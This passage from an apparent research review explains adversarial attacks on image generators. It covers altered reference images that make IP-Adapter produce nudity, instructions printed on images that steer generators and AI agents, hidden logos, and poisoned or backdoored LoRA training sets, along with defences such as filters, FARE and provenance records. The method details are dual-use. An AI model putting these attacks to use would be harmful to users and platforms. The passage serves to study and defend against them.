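A user who loads no adapters from strangers can still receive an attacker's content through a reference image. The innocent-looking painting described earlier, for example, made a hosted generator return nudity. Chen and colleagues call this the hijacking attack in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, because ordinary users carry it out without knowing. The attacker posts a slightly altered copy of a well-known painting, or of a shop's photo of a garment, among the ordinary copies online and waits for someone to give it to a generator that uses IP-Adapter.

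This attack would work better through an image than through a text prompt, because an altered painting still looks like the original. Chen and colleagues examined the adversarial prompts in earlier research and found that most contained nonsense words or openly sexual terms, which few people would copy into a generator.

### Why a faint change is enough

The attacker starts with an ordinary picture x and an unsafe picture u, and looks for an altered picture x′ that solves

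minimise dist(f(x′), f(u)), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i

Here f is the image encoder, dist measures how far apart two sets of features are, and i indexes the pixels' colour values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the limit allows a change of up to eight steps. A value of 120, for instance, can become anything from 112 to 128.

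To find x′, a program calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would bring the features closer to those of u. It changes each value slightly in the better direction, brings any that have passed the limit back to it, and repeats.

These small changes matter because there are many of them and they all move a feature in the same direction. Suppose a picture has 150,000 colour values, and changing any one of them by one step moves the feature by 0.00001. Changing every value by eight steps, each in the direction that increases the feature, raises it by 150,000 × 8 × 0.00001 = 12. If the directions were random, as in ordinary camera noise, most of the changes would cancel and the feature would typically move by about 0.03.

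Chen and colleagues tried two distance measures. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths, usually worked better. CLIP's training gives similar pictures features that point in similar directions, so a generator trained on those features learns to produce the same subject from features that point in the same direction.

The attacker needs a copy of the encoder but not of the generator. The generator receives only the encoder's features, so if the altered picture's features f(x′) are close to the unsafe picture's features f(u), it draws roughly what it would have drawn from the unsafe picture. IP-Adapter relies on encoders that anyone can download. The five text-to-image systems in the study used only three such encoders, and one altered picture can work against every generator that takes the same features from the same encoder.

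A company could keep its encoder secret. To simulate this, Chen and colleagues prepared pictures with one public encoder and tested them on two systems that used different encoders. Even with colour changes of up to 16 steps, twice the usual limit, at most 29.3% of the outputs were unsafe, but a better choice of stand-in encoder raised the maximum to 73.6%. Changes this large are easier to notice, so secrecy would make the attack harder, but a company couldn't rely on it.

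### How often the attack worked

The main test paired each of 20 paintings with 50 text prompts, giving 1,000 outputs for every system and setting. Outputs counted as unsafe if an automatic safety checker flagged them. The test included Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Kolors, a generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. The table shows the share of unsafe outputs with cosine alignment for the whole-picture and patch versions of IP-Adapter.

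| Reference | Weight | SD 1.5, whole picture | SD 1.5, patches | SDXL, whole picture | SDXL, patches | Kolors, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered painting | 0.25 | 21.7% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Altered painting | 0.5 | 86.5% | 69.8% | 41.8% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| Altered painting | 0.75 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 79.9% | 94.7% | 76.0% |
| Altered painting | 1.0 | 95.3% | 94.6% | 85.1% | 95.8% | 77.0% |
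| Clean painting | 1.0 | 4.5% | 7.0% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

A low reference weight protects the user mainly because the picture then has little effect on the output. At a weight of 0.25, even the openly unsafe picture produced unsafe outputs only 2.4% to 22.0% of the time. A user who wants to copy a painter's style closely will turn the weight up, which also strengthens the attack.

A second program, which detects exposed body parts, gave lower rates at full weight, from 54.1% to 81.4%. Chen and colleagues found that this detector often misses nudity in poor-quality pictures, and that the safety checker sometimes flags harmless abstract ones. The true rates probably lie between the two measurements. The evidence is also limited because the test used only 20 paintings and one unsafe target, and 50 outputs from the same altered painting are not 50 independent tests of the attack.

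Fainter changes also worked. At full weight, the safety checker flagged 43.7% to 89.2% of outputs when the changes were limited to four steps, and 20.7% to 55.5% when they were limited to two. An attacker can therefore give up some reliability to make the alteration harder to see. This could matter for pictures with large plain areas, where the team admits its method may leave visible noise.

Virtual try-on services, which show a customer wearing a garment from a shop's photo, have the same weakness. The researchers altered 20 garment photos and used a system called IDM-VTON to place each garment on 50 pictures of people. The checker flagged 83.3% of the outputs, compared with 5.4% for clean garment photos. The attack worked even though the attacker had no access to the separate network that IDM-VTON uses to read the garment's texture.

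Some face-swapping systems can be harder for an attacker to control because they combine CLIP with a face-recognition network. In one such system for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with settings that favoured the face-recognition network, an attack on CLIP alone raised the output's identity score only from 0.04 to 0.06, while an attack on the face-recognition network raised it to 0.37. A second encoder does not remove the risk, because an attacker can alter an image to target both at once.

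The attack is less effective when a generator copies its references loosely. Chen and colleagues also tested T2I-Adapter, an older add-on that imitates style loosely. The altered paintings produced unsafe outputs 10.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the unsafe picture itself. With another model, which makes variations of a picture, the figures were 98.3% and 99.6%. Developers who make a generator copy its references more faithfully may therefore also make the generator easier to hijack.

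These tests start once the generator has the picture. For the earlier steps, Chen and colleagues argue that many sites let anyone post pictures and that search engines sell advertising, but they did not test how many people would download an altered copy. If an attacker had posted one of 20 equally visible copies of a painting, about 50 of every 1,000 people who used the painting would pick the altered one, and they could try another copy after one bad result. A few dozen shocked customers might still be enough for a damaging story about the company that runs the generator.

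### Whether compression and resizing remove the change

The study assumed that the altered picture reaches the generator as a PNG file, which keeps colour values exactly. Pictures on the web are often JPEG files, which store them only approximately. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. If it rounds to the nearest multiple of 10, a strength that the attacker has raised from 40 to 44 goes back to 40, but one raised to 46 becomes 50. Compression can therefore erase some of an alteration and leave or even enlarge the rest.

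Chen and colleagues did not test JPEG compression as a defence because, they argued, an attacker can prepare for it and a good result would give false confidence. They did get altered pictures through two live services, the public IDM-VTON demonstration and Kolors, so the change can survive some real uploads. They concede that a service with harsher compression might defeat it.

The closest measurement comes from people trying to protect their own photos. *Adapter Shield* (2025) describes faint changes that stop IP-Adapter and similar tools from copying a picture without permission. Mild noise and blur were included in preparing the changes, which held up well against both but less well against light JPEG compression. Preparing for JPEG may improve the result. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) reports a "JPEG survival rate" of 91.3% for changes of at most eight steps. However, it tested only four pictures,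 and it targeted DreamBooth training, which uses pictures to alter the weights, rather than IP-Adapter.

Research on other kinds of model suggests that the effect of compression on an attack depends heavily on its strength. *DRIFT* (2026) attacked models that control robots, using a patch rather than a faint change across the whole picture. At JPEG quality 75 or higher, the attack still succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on two of four sets of tasks. At about 50 to 60 and below, it almost stopped working on three of the four. When the attacker prepared for quality 50, the success rate rose from 2% to 28.7%, still far below the rate without compression. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found a similar pattern with programs that detect AI-made pictures. Light compression weakened the attack slightly, but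 heavier compression made the detectors themselves less accurate.

The same trade-off applies to a generator, since strong compression would also damage the brushwork or fabric that the user wants to copy. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so it should also weaken fine noise, but Chen and colleagues did not measure its effect. Saving a downloaded reference as a smaller JPEG might help, especially if the attacker did not expect it, but the user could not tell whether it had worked.

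### Filters, erased concepts and sturdier encoders

A company can check the reference image before generating anything. The attack moves the image's features towards an unsafe subject, which a filter can measure. With one encoder, clean paintings had an average cosine similarity of 0.169 to the word "Nudity", and altered ones 0.296. The spread within each group was small, so a cut-off of about 0.25 would separate most of them. However, the filter has to be set up for each unsafe subject, so a check for nudity might miss an alteration that adds a horror face or a political symbol.

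A filter on the finished picture catches more kinds of alteration because it checks the content regardless of how it got there. But the two detectors in the study missed between 3.2% and 14.4% of unsafe outputs, depending on the generator. Chen and colleagues also made an altered picture whose outputs passed the filter on Kolors' web service about 60% of the time.

Some developers instead try to remove a subject from the generator, a technique called concept erasure. Most of these methods are designed for text prompts. With ESD-u, at most 39.8% of outputs were unsafe under a strong text attack, but the share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added IP-Adapter and used an altered picture. Another method, SafeGen, blurs nudity. At full weight, the body-part detector found nudity in only 16.6% of SafeGen's outputs, but the safety checker still flagged 95.7%. The strongest settings of a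 third method, SLD, suppressed more sexual content but also made the generator follow harmless references less closely.

None of these defences gives the user the picture they asked for. A filter blocks the image, and a generator with unsafe concepts erased still works from the wrong features, so it draws something that is neither the unsafe subject nor the painting. To restore the intended result, a defence has to correct the features.

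Adversarial training teaches the encoder to give nearly the same features to a picture and to slightly altered copies of it. Chen and colleagues replaced the CLIP encoder with a version trained with a method called FARE. The table shows the share of outputs at full weight that the safety checker flagged.

| System | Altered picture, original encoder | Altered picture, FARE | Clean picture, FARE |
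|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, patches | 94.6% | 33.8% | 12.5% |
| SDXL, patches | 95.8% | 26.9% | 7.3% |
| Virtual try-on | 83.3% | 7.8% | 5.6% |

The body-part detector found nudity in only 4.1% and 2.1% of the outputs from the two text-to-image systems, so many of the remaining alarms may be false. The outputs also looked more like the intended painting, with similarity scores of 0.66 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.64 on SDXL. Clean references scored 0.73 and 0.75. SafeGen and SAFREE, another erasure method, scored only 0.52 and 0.53 with altered references.

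FARE makes the generator less accurate with faces. When users swapped in a clean face, FARE lowered the identity score from 0.41 to 0.29 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.35 to 0.19 on SDXL. The team suspects that the photos used to retrain the encoder contained too few faces. It also warns that an attacker could use a kind of change that wasn't included in the encoder's training. A service for paintings or clothes could reasonably accept the loss, but a portrait service might not.

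### Writing and hidden logos inside a picture

An attacker can also steer a generator by adding something meaningful to the reference image, such as a word. *Not Just Text* (2024) showed that words printed on a reference image shift the output of generators that use CLIP, and that common safeguards do little to prevent this. Many of CLIP's training images presumably contained writing, so a printed word can affect the features CLIP extracts much as the object it names would.

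In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) printed whole instructions, such as "make the character naked", on photos of faces, then asked for a film-style photo or a figure on a stage. With IP-Adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average match between the outputs and the word "naked" rose from 16.3 to 20.7 on a CLIP-based scale. Text at a quarter of full opacity also had an effect. The averages don't measure how many outputs contained nudity.

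Adding "ignore the text in the image" to the prompt barely helped, lowering the score from 20.7 to 20.3. IP-Adapter encodes the prompt and the picture separately, so the warning cannot change how the image encoder processes the text. In the examples shown, two commercial systems, Dreamina and one that Cheng and colleagues call GPT-4, followed the planted text, while Midjourney and GPT-4o resisted it.

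Newer editing models are designed to accept instructions drawn on a picture, so a user can circle an object or draw an arrow instead of describing the change. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial editors often carry out harmful requests made this way, although in its tests the user was the attacker. If an attacker instead added an arrow or a large caption to a painting that someone else downloaded, the victim would probably notice it.

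A faint logo is harder to notice but can still change the output. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) hid logos in pictures by changing the colour values inside each logo's outline by only two steps. They asked commercial editors to add an object to each picture, without naming a brand. For example, if the picture hid a Mercedes-Benz logo, a request to let a dog drive a car could produce a Mercedes. The logo appeared in 52.3% of pictures edited with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36.5% of those edited with GPT Image 1.5, compared with 2.7% when no logo was hidden.

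The attacker doesn't need an encoder or have to calculate the best pixel changes, because the editing model detects a shape that people overlook. The measured rates apply to favourable conditions, since the researchers chose editing requests that suited each logo and made the starting pictures with large plain backgrounds. In a separate test, the hidden Mercedes logo appeared in 45% of pictures when the user asked for a car and in 4% when the user asked for a bag. Busy backgrounds also sharply reduced the effect.

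Sun and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters that made a generator hide the logo in its own pictures. The logo was too faint to see in those pictures, but it became visible in about a third of the edited versions. A malicious adapter can thus produce an altered reference image. The person who publishes the picture may not know the logo is there, and someone who later edits it would probably blame the editing tool when the logo appears.

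As a defence, the team repainted the plain background before editing, and 87.4% of the resulting pictures had no logo. About half of the Gemini pictures had no logo even without this step. If the 87.4% figure covers all the test pictures, repainting reduced the logo rate from roughly 52% to 13%. Repainting the background would not remove an alteration in the main subject.

The IP-Adapter results apply only partly to these newer systems. FLUX.1 Kontext has no separate CLIP features for an attacker to match, so the 77.0% to 95.8% range is weak evidence about it. Some open editors, including Qwen-Image-Edit, pass the picture through a language model that can process images. An attacker could try the same kind of calculation on that model because its weights are public, but whether it works would still need testing. Commercial companies keep their encoders private, and altered pictures transferred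 poorly between encoders unless the attacker took extra measures. The hidden-logo results are better evidence for commercial editors because Sun and colleagues tested those editors directly.

### Generators that find their own references

In all these cases, the user has seen the reference. Some newer systems put an agent, a language model that can use tools such as web search, in front of the generator. The agent in *ToolArtist* (2026) searches for information and reference images, writes a prompt, and passes the prompt and images to the drawing tool. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) explains that the live web is useful because it can supply pictures of people or products too new for a fixed collection. Users of these systems may see only the final image, not the references used to make it.

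*World-To-Image* (2025) instructs its agent to judge each picture by how well it matches the search, how good it looks, how useful it would be and what it adds to the other candidates, and to choose at least one. These criteria concern the picture's appearance, not who posted it or whether it has a record of its origin, so an altered copy of a good photo would score almost as well as the original.

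An attacker still has to get the picture into the search results. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025), a study of systems that answer questions from scanned documents, explains that the system must retrieve the planted picture and the picture must then change the answer. *Vis-Poison* (2026) measured both steps with collections of 30,000 pictures. The question-answering systems retrieved the edited pictures in about 57% to 88% of cases and gave the attacker's answer in roughly 40% to 65%. Those systems answer in text and search a closed collection. On the open web, a planted picture competes with far more material, and a search engine may rank an unknown site low, so the rates could be much lower.

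Text in a picture could also influence the agent before the picture reaches the generator. Cheng and colleagues printed instructions such as "just output sorry" on photos and asked language models about the contents. GPT-4o followed that instruction in 60% of tests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66.5%. Telling them to ignore the text reduced the rates to 12% and 50%. Both models are now old, and a newer agent may be less susceptible, but an attacker could use a similar instruction to try to make an agent choose a particular reference or add a brand to its prompt.

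Unlike a basic IP-Adapter system, an agent can also check its output. *ToolArtist* instructs its agent to examine each finished picture and, if something is wrong, to change the prompt or replace a reference and generate the picture again. This could catch an unexpected nude before the user sees it, but it would help less against a hidden logo, because a car with a Mercedes badge still satisfies a request for a car. Cropping may also help by chance. The agent in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* has to isolate the subject of each reference, which could remove a logo from the background but not an alteration to the subject itself.

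If an unwanted result gets through, the user may find it hard to tell which image caused it. Someone who chose a single painting can remove it and try again. But an agent may have combined several pictures from different sites, and unless it keeps them and lists their addresses, nobody can find the cause by leaving out one picture at a time.

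## How collected pictures can poison an adapter trained on them

An altered picture can also do harm when an adapter is trained on it, because its effect stays in the adapter's weights. Some authors deliberately build backdoors into their adapters, but an honest author can also publish a harmful adapter after training it on pictures that somebody else altered. The author may then mislead users by describing the adapter in good faith.

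### Logos that appear without a trigger

A LoRA trained on photos of one person may also reproduce the sofa that was in most of the photos. During training, the model learns to connect the contents of each image with the words in its caption. It can tie the sofa to the word "sofa" if the caption includes it, but if no word accounts for the sofa, the model may learn to draw it whatever the prompt. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this familiar fault.

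In one experiment, researchers trained SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. The model then produced pictures that included the toy when given the prompt "a cozy campfire scene".

An attacker could take an attractive set of training pictures, add a logo to some or all of them, and upload the set to a site such as Hugging Face. Jang and colleagues wrote a program that puts the logo where it looks natural, for example on a backpack, and adapts it to the style of each picture. The captions stay the same. Someone who downloads the set and trains an adapter on it gets an adapter that adds the logo to new pictures.

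The main test used LoRAs for SDXL and eight invented logos that could not have been in the base model's training data. One training set had 3,000 pictures from the commercial generator Midjourney, and the other had 78 tarot cards in a single style. For each share, the table includes the calculated number of altered pictures.

| Share of the set altered | Midjourney: altered pictures | Midjourney: outputs with the logo | Tarot: altered pictures | Tarot: outputs with the logo |
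|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 750 | 10.5% | About 20 | 14.3% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 25.6% | 39 | 21.3% |
| 100% | 3,000 | 45.0% | 78 | 39.7% |

The researchers measured these rates by generating 100 pictures from new prompts that did not mention a logo, then using a detection program to search the pictures for it. People and GPT-4o agreed with the program on 85% of the pictures in which it had found the logo, so the true rates could be lower. They could also be higher, because the program may have missed heavily stylised logos, and the check did not cover pictures in which it had found none.

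The attacker needs control over much of the training set, which is easy if the adapter's author downloads the whole set from the attacker and much harder if the author picks pictures from many sites. But a smaller share is enough if the attacker ties the logo to a particular caption phrase or object. When only the altered pictures had "4K, high quality" in their captions, 150 of them among 3,000 put the logo in 45.5% of outputs. Putting the logo only on backpacks gave a similar result, 48.5%. The unaltered pictures interfere less in these versions because few of them share the phrase or object.

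The logo is a visible part of each picture, so the attacker doesn't have to design it for one base model. When every training picture contained the logo, LoRAs for FLUX drew it in 23.9% of outputs for the Midjourney set and 33.9% for the tarot set. This makes the attack more relevant to current adapters than MasqLoRA, which rarely worked on FLUX.

The logo can also spread through generated pictures. Jang and colleagues trained a second model on the outputs of a poisoned one, and the second model's pictures contained the logo too. When half of the first model's pictures contained the logo, training on them had about the same effect as training on a set with half its pictures altered. An adapter trained on pictures from someone else's poisoned adapter can therefore reproduce the logo even if its author never downloaded the original set.

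Checking pictures one at a time is a poor defence. People shown 25 altered and 25 original pictures in mixed order flagged few of the altered ones, even though the team had warned them that some might be manipulated. GPT-4o rejected altered pictures only slightly more often than originals. These conditions favoured the attacker, because the team chose visually busy pictures for the Midjourney set and left out those where the logo looked unrealistic.

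GPT-4o was better at spotting the logo when it saw several pictures together. A strange emblem can pass for part of the design on one tarot card but looks suspicious when it appears on 20. Once GPT-4o had noticed the logo in one picture, it kept finding it in others. Jang and colleagues show examples of this but no detection rate, and they say one version of the check still missed some altered pictures.

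### A copyrighted picture in pieces

A different attack hides a whole picture by spreading its parts across the training set. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, imagine a copyright owner who wants grounds to sue a company that trains image generators. The owner needs the generator to reproduce the protected picture, but the company might remove any obvious copy from its training data. Their method, SilentBadDiffusion, works in four steps:

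1. The owner divides the picture into about five recognisable elements, each with a short description.
2. A program creates new pictures around each element and includes its description in their captions.
3. The company trains its model on these pictures along with ordinary ones.
4. The owner enters a prompt that lists all the descriptions, and the model combines the elements into something close to the original.

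Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion itself, mostly version 1.4, and did not test a LoRA. In the experiment with the largest training sets, they used 20 target pictures and made an average of 118 altered pictures for each. When these were mixed with 5,000 clean pictures, the model copied the target in 25.2% of outputs. The rate fell to 15.7% with 10,000 clean pictures and to 1.1% with 60,000. Even 1.1% might be enough for a lawsuit, because the picture's owner could repeat the prompt and expect a copy about once in 90 attempts. With only 36 altered pictures among 10,000 clean ones, the model produced copies 3.7% of the time, and with six it produced none.

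An output counted as a copy if a copy-detection program gave it a similarity score above 0.5. To support this threshold, the team scored a pair of pictures from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The pair scored 0.47, so it would not have counted as a copy. The altered training picture most similar to each target scored about 0.43 to 0.44 on average. A company that used a slightly lower threshold might catch some of these pictures, and a court would not decide the matter by a similarity score.

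The claim in the paper's title, that stronger models are easier to attack, rests on tests of five closely related versions of Stable Diffusion. On a set of Pokémon pictures, the success rate rose from 8.6% for version 1.1 to 32.9% for version 1.4, then fell to 31.4% for version 1.5. These results may not apply to a different design such as FLUX, or to a LoRA. A few dozen altered pictures would make up a large share of a typical LoRA's training set, but a small adapter might not learn to combine the pieces.

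### Pictures that artists alter to deter training

Some altered pictures come from artists who don't want anyone to train on their work. Nightshade is a University of Chicago tool for such artists. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nightshade* that artists can ask companies not to collect their pictures, but companies can ignore the request and artists can't reliably find out if they do. The tool is meant to deter companies from ignoring such requests. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days.

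Nightshade might slightly alter a picture of a dog so that the generator's image encoder gives it features close to those of a cat. The calculation resembles the one used to alter the paintings in the previous section. The picture still looks like a dog to a person, and it is correctly captioned as one. A model trained on enough of these pictures learns to draw cats when prompted for dogs.

A few poisoned pictures can have a large effect because only other pictures of the same subject counteract them. In one dataset of 600 million pictures, the word "dog" appeared in about 0.1% of captions. Ordinary dog pictures also differ widely, so they change the weights in many directions, while Nightshade's pictures all change them in the same direction.

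Shan and colleagues trained one base model from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing ones, including SDXL, with 100,000 pictures each. About 50 altered pictures made the attack succeed in 70% to 80% of outputs, and 200 raised the rate above 84%. A reliable attack using openly mislabelled pictures required 500 to 1,000. The attack counted as successful if a CLIP classifier assigned the output to anything other than the requested object or style, so a dog prompt that produced a boat would count. Unpoisoned models produced such mismatches less than 8% of the time.

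The damage also spread to related words. A model poisoned on "dog" drew puppies and huskies badly. When the researchers attacked 250 subjects with 100 pictures each, the model's output got worse even for prompts they had not targeted.

Common filters did not stop the attack. One flagged pictures that caused unusually large errors in training. It caught 47% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. That left 159 of the 300 altered pictures, which was more than the attack needed. Replacing every caption with a computer-written one reduced the success rate by less than six percentage points, because the captioning program also described the altered pictures as showing a dog.

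Nightshade is not designed to disrupt LoRAs. Shan and colleagues contrast it with their earlier tool, Glaze, and another team's similar tool, Mist, which aim to stop people from copying an artist's style by training on 10 to 20 pictures. Both are designed for cases where most of the training pictures are protected, which could easily happen when someone trains an adapter on one artist's portfolio. The adapter would probably imitate the artist badly. That would waste its maker's time but pose much less risk to later users than a hidden logo.

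### Older poisoning methods tested through a LoRA

The best counter-evidence is the comparison mentioned earlier, in which Chen and colleagues tested each older method with 50 training pictures, ten of them poisoned. The table shows how often the attackers' chosen content appeared.

| Method | Nike logo | Web address | Sexual images | Bloody images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean LoRA, no attack | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
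| Nightshade | 6.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| BackdoorBias | 6.4% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 7.2% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| AMP | 7.4% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| LegacyBA | 3.2% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| LoRATK | 4.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoisonLoRA | 97.2% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 95.0% |

The comparison scored the older methods on PoisonLoRA's goals rather than their own. Nightshade, for example, is meant to make a word produce the wrong thing. A LoRA that ruined every picture of sportswear would have done what Nightshade was designed for, but would have scored zero unless a Nike logo appeared. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the older attacks were designed for training whole models on large datasets and are "not directly comparable". LegacyBA and LoRATK, however, were designed for LoRAs, so their failure is more informative.

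Chen and colleagues did not test Silent Branding or SilentBadDiffusion. The Silent Branding results show that altered pictures can affect a LoRA even when the attacker has no control over its training. Those results also agree with Chen and colleagues' findings better than the two studies' headline figures suggest. With about 20 of 78 tarot cards altered, Jang and colleagues' adapters drew the logo 14.3% of the time, and the higher rates required altering at least half the set.

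The size of the adapter may also matter. In Chen and colleagues' own attack, the web address almost never appeared with the smallest adapter they tried, but appeared in over 95% of pictures with a larger one. These methods probably pose little risk to an honest author with a few altered pictures in a small, mixed set, but they pose a greater risk to someone who trains on a stranger's complete dataset.

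### Removing the artists' alterations

People who train models can try to clean the pictures first. LightShed, presented by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, was built to show that they can. According to the University of Cambridge, it checks whether a picture contains a known kind of alteration, uses public examples of protected pictures to learn what that alteration looks like, and then removes it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the last step as

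x_clean = x − δ̂

where x is the protected picture and δ̂ is LightShed's estimate of the change that the artist's tool added. The better the estimate, the closer the result is to the unprotected original.

The university reports that LightShed detected pictures protected with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. LightShed learns from examples, so it might miss pictures protected with a new tool until somebody collects examples of that tool's output. LightShed would also be a poor defence against Silent Branding, because it searches for faint patterns and suppresses the picture's subject matter, which includes a logo on a backpack.

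Earlier attempts at removal led to updates and replies. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested version 2.0 of Glaze on the work of a cartoon artist who had given permission. The new version changed the pictures more visibly but protected them no better against a method that adds noise and then enlarges the picture with an AI model. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team released version 2.1, said it resisted such methods better, and argued that removal damages the picture. *GLEAN* presented a removal method trained on version 2.1 and reported promising results.

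*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) points out that artists have only one chance to protect a picture. Once it is online, they can't update the copies other people have saved, but those people can wait for a better tool to remove the protection.

Artists object to removal because it puts their work back into use after they have refused permission. Shan and colleagues had argued that Nightshade would help artists even if companies learned to detect it, because a company would then leave the marked pictures out of its training data. With a tool like LightShed, the company could clean the pictures and train on them anyway. Removal may also create a legal problem. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), a reply to an earlier removal method, cites an article on liability under US law for removing copyright information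 from a work. Whether an invisible alteration counts as copyright information is a separate question.

LightShed's developers present their work as a warning to artists that existing tools offer "only a false sense of protection", in the words of TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025). Foerster has called for stronger tools designed around artists' needs. The LightShed project page offers the code only on request and for research, which makes misuse harder, but others could still build a similar tool from the published method.

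### Links whose pictures change

Many large training sets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a domain name's registration lapses, somebody else can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. The list stays the same, but anyone who downloads the pictures after that gets the new one.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that attackers could poison real datasets. They estimated that for $60 an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control about 40,000 of the 400 million pictures listed in LAION-400M, or 0.01%. Wang and colleagues used far fewer, 118 for each target. However, the attacker could only buy domains that were for sale, so most of those 40,000 pictures might be unrelated to the subject of the attack.

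Wang and colleagues consider this a practical way to deliver their altered pictures, but note that captions are harder to change because a company may already have downloaded them with the list. This seriously hinders SilentBadDiffusion, which depends on particular phrases in the captions. The version of Silent Branding that needs no trigger does not change the captions, but it requires a much larger share of the training set than 0.01%.

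Adapter authors rarely train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but the pictures behind even a list of 50 links can change. An author may check every picture, delete the files to save space, and download them again a year later to train a new version. The earlier check doesn't cover the new downloads, so the author should keep the original files.

### Pictures that nobody should have used

A picture can be unfit for training even if nobody has altered it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links used to train versions of Stable Diffusion, linked to over 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links to known or suspected abuse material with the help of child-protection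 organisations. The revision could not change copies of the old list that people had already downloaded, or models they had trained from it.

Wang and colleagues had used part of the LAION data before the discovery, when researchers widely considered it acceptable. Their Pokémon set was also subject to a copyright takedown. They then chose COYO-700M for their larger experiments and said they were confident that it raised no ethical or legal concerns. But they also say that its creators gathered pictures and captions from web pages much as LAION's did. The lack of known problems in COYO-700M was weak evidence that it had none, as it had been for LAION before anyone searched it.

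An adapter's author can look at every picture in a training set of 30, which is impossible with five billion. Looking will reveal some unsuitable pictures, but it often can't show whether the person in a photo agreed to its publication, let alone to its use in an adapter. A private photo that a former partner posted may look the same as one that the subject chose to share. Cleaning tools such as LightShed don't help because the photo has no alteration to remove. If the subject later gets the photo taken down, the adapter can still reproduce that person's face or body.

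## What provenance records can prove about images and adapters

An image rarely shows who first posted it or how it has been altered since, and an adapter's weights reveal even less. A provenance record is meant to document who made a file, what they made it from, and how it has changed. Most such records depend on two cryptographic tools, the hash and the digital signature.

### What a hash and a signature prove

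A SHA256 hash, the file identifier described earlier, always has 64 characters, whether the file contains one word or a 100-megabyte adapter. Any change to the file produces a completely different hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If a download's hash matches the one its author published, the user has an exact copy of the author's file.

This check fails if an attacker takes over the download page and replaces both the file and the hash beside it. A digital signature prevents this by tying the hash to a key that the attacker doesn't have. The signer creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. RSA, a common method, makes a signature s from a hash h and checks it with

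s = hᵈ mod n, and h = sᵉ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The private key is d, and the public key consists of n and e. With the toy values n = 33, d = 7 and e = 3, a file whose hash is 4 gets the signature 16, because 4⁷ is 16,384 and dividing that by 33 leaves 16. Anyone can then calculate 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, the hash of the file. If somebody swaps in a file whose hash is 5, the calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. Real keys use an n of more than 600 digits, so nobody can feasibly work out d from the public key.

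A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file. That person may have stolen the key, and the signature doesn't show whether the file is safe. Someone who makes a backdoored LoRA can sign it like any other file, and the signature would then show only that the LoRA, including its backdoor, hasn't changed since it was signed.

### How Content Credentials record a picture's history

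The main system for pictures is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe are among its members, according to TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*. A camera, editing program or image generator that supports the standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to each picture. C2PA's specification describes how a program builds one:

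1. The program writes statements about the picture, called assertions. They can cover the camera, the time and any edits, and must include whether the program created the picture or opened an existing one.
2. If the picture incorporates earlier pictures, the program can list them as ingredients. It then has to check any credentials they have and record the result.
3. The program hashes the picture's data and adds the hash to the assertions. This step, called hard binding, ties the manifest to one exact version of the picture.
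4. The program combines references to all the assertions into a claim and signs it.
5. The program usually embeds the finished manifest in the picture file, though it can also store it elsewhere.

A validator, the software that checks the picture, recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. It also examines the signer's certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the key. The coalition prefers established technology, so it uses X.509 certificates, which secure websites also use (C2PA, 2025).

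Anyone can issue a certificate to themselves, so the validator also needs a list of trusted authorities. C2PA maintains a list of authorities that issue certificates to signing hardware and software. A trusted signature therefore usually identifies a camera or program, and the certificate doesn't have to name the photographer. In 2024, C2PA removed the fields for identifying people from its core specification.

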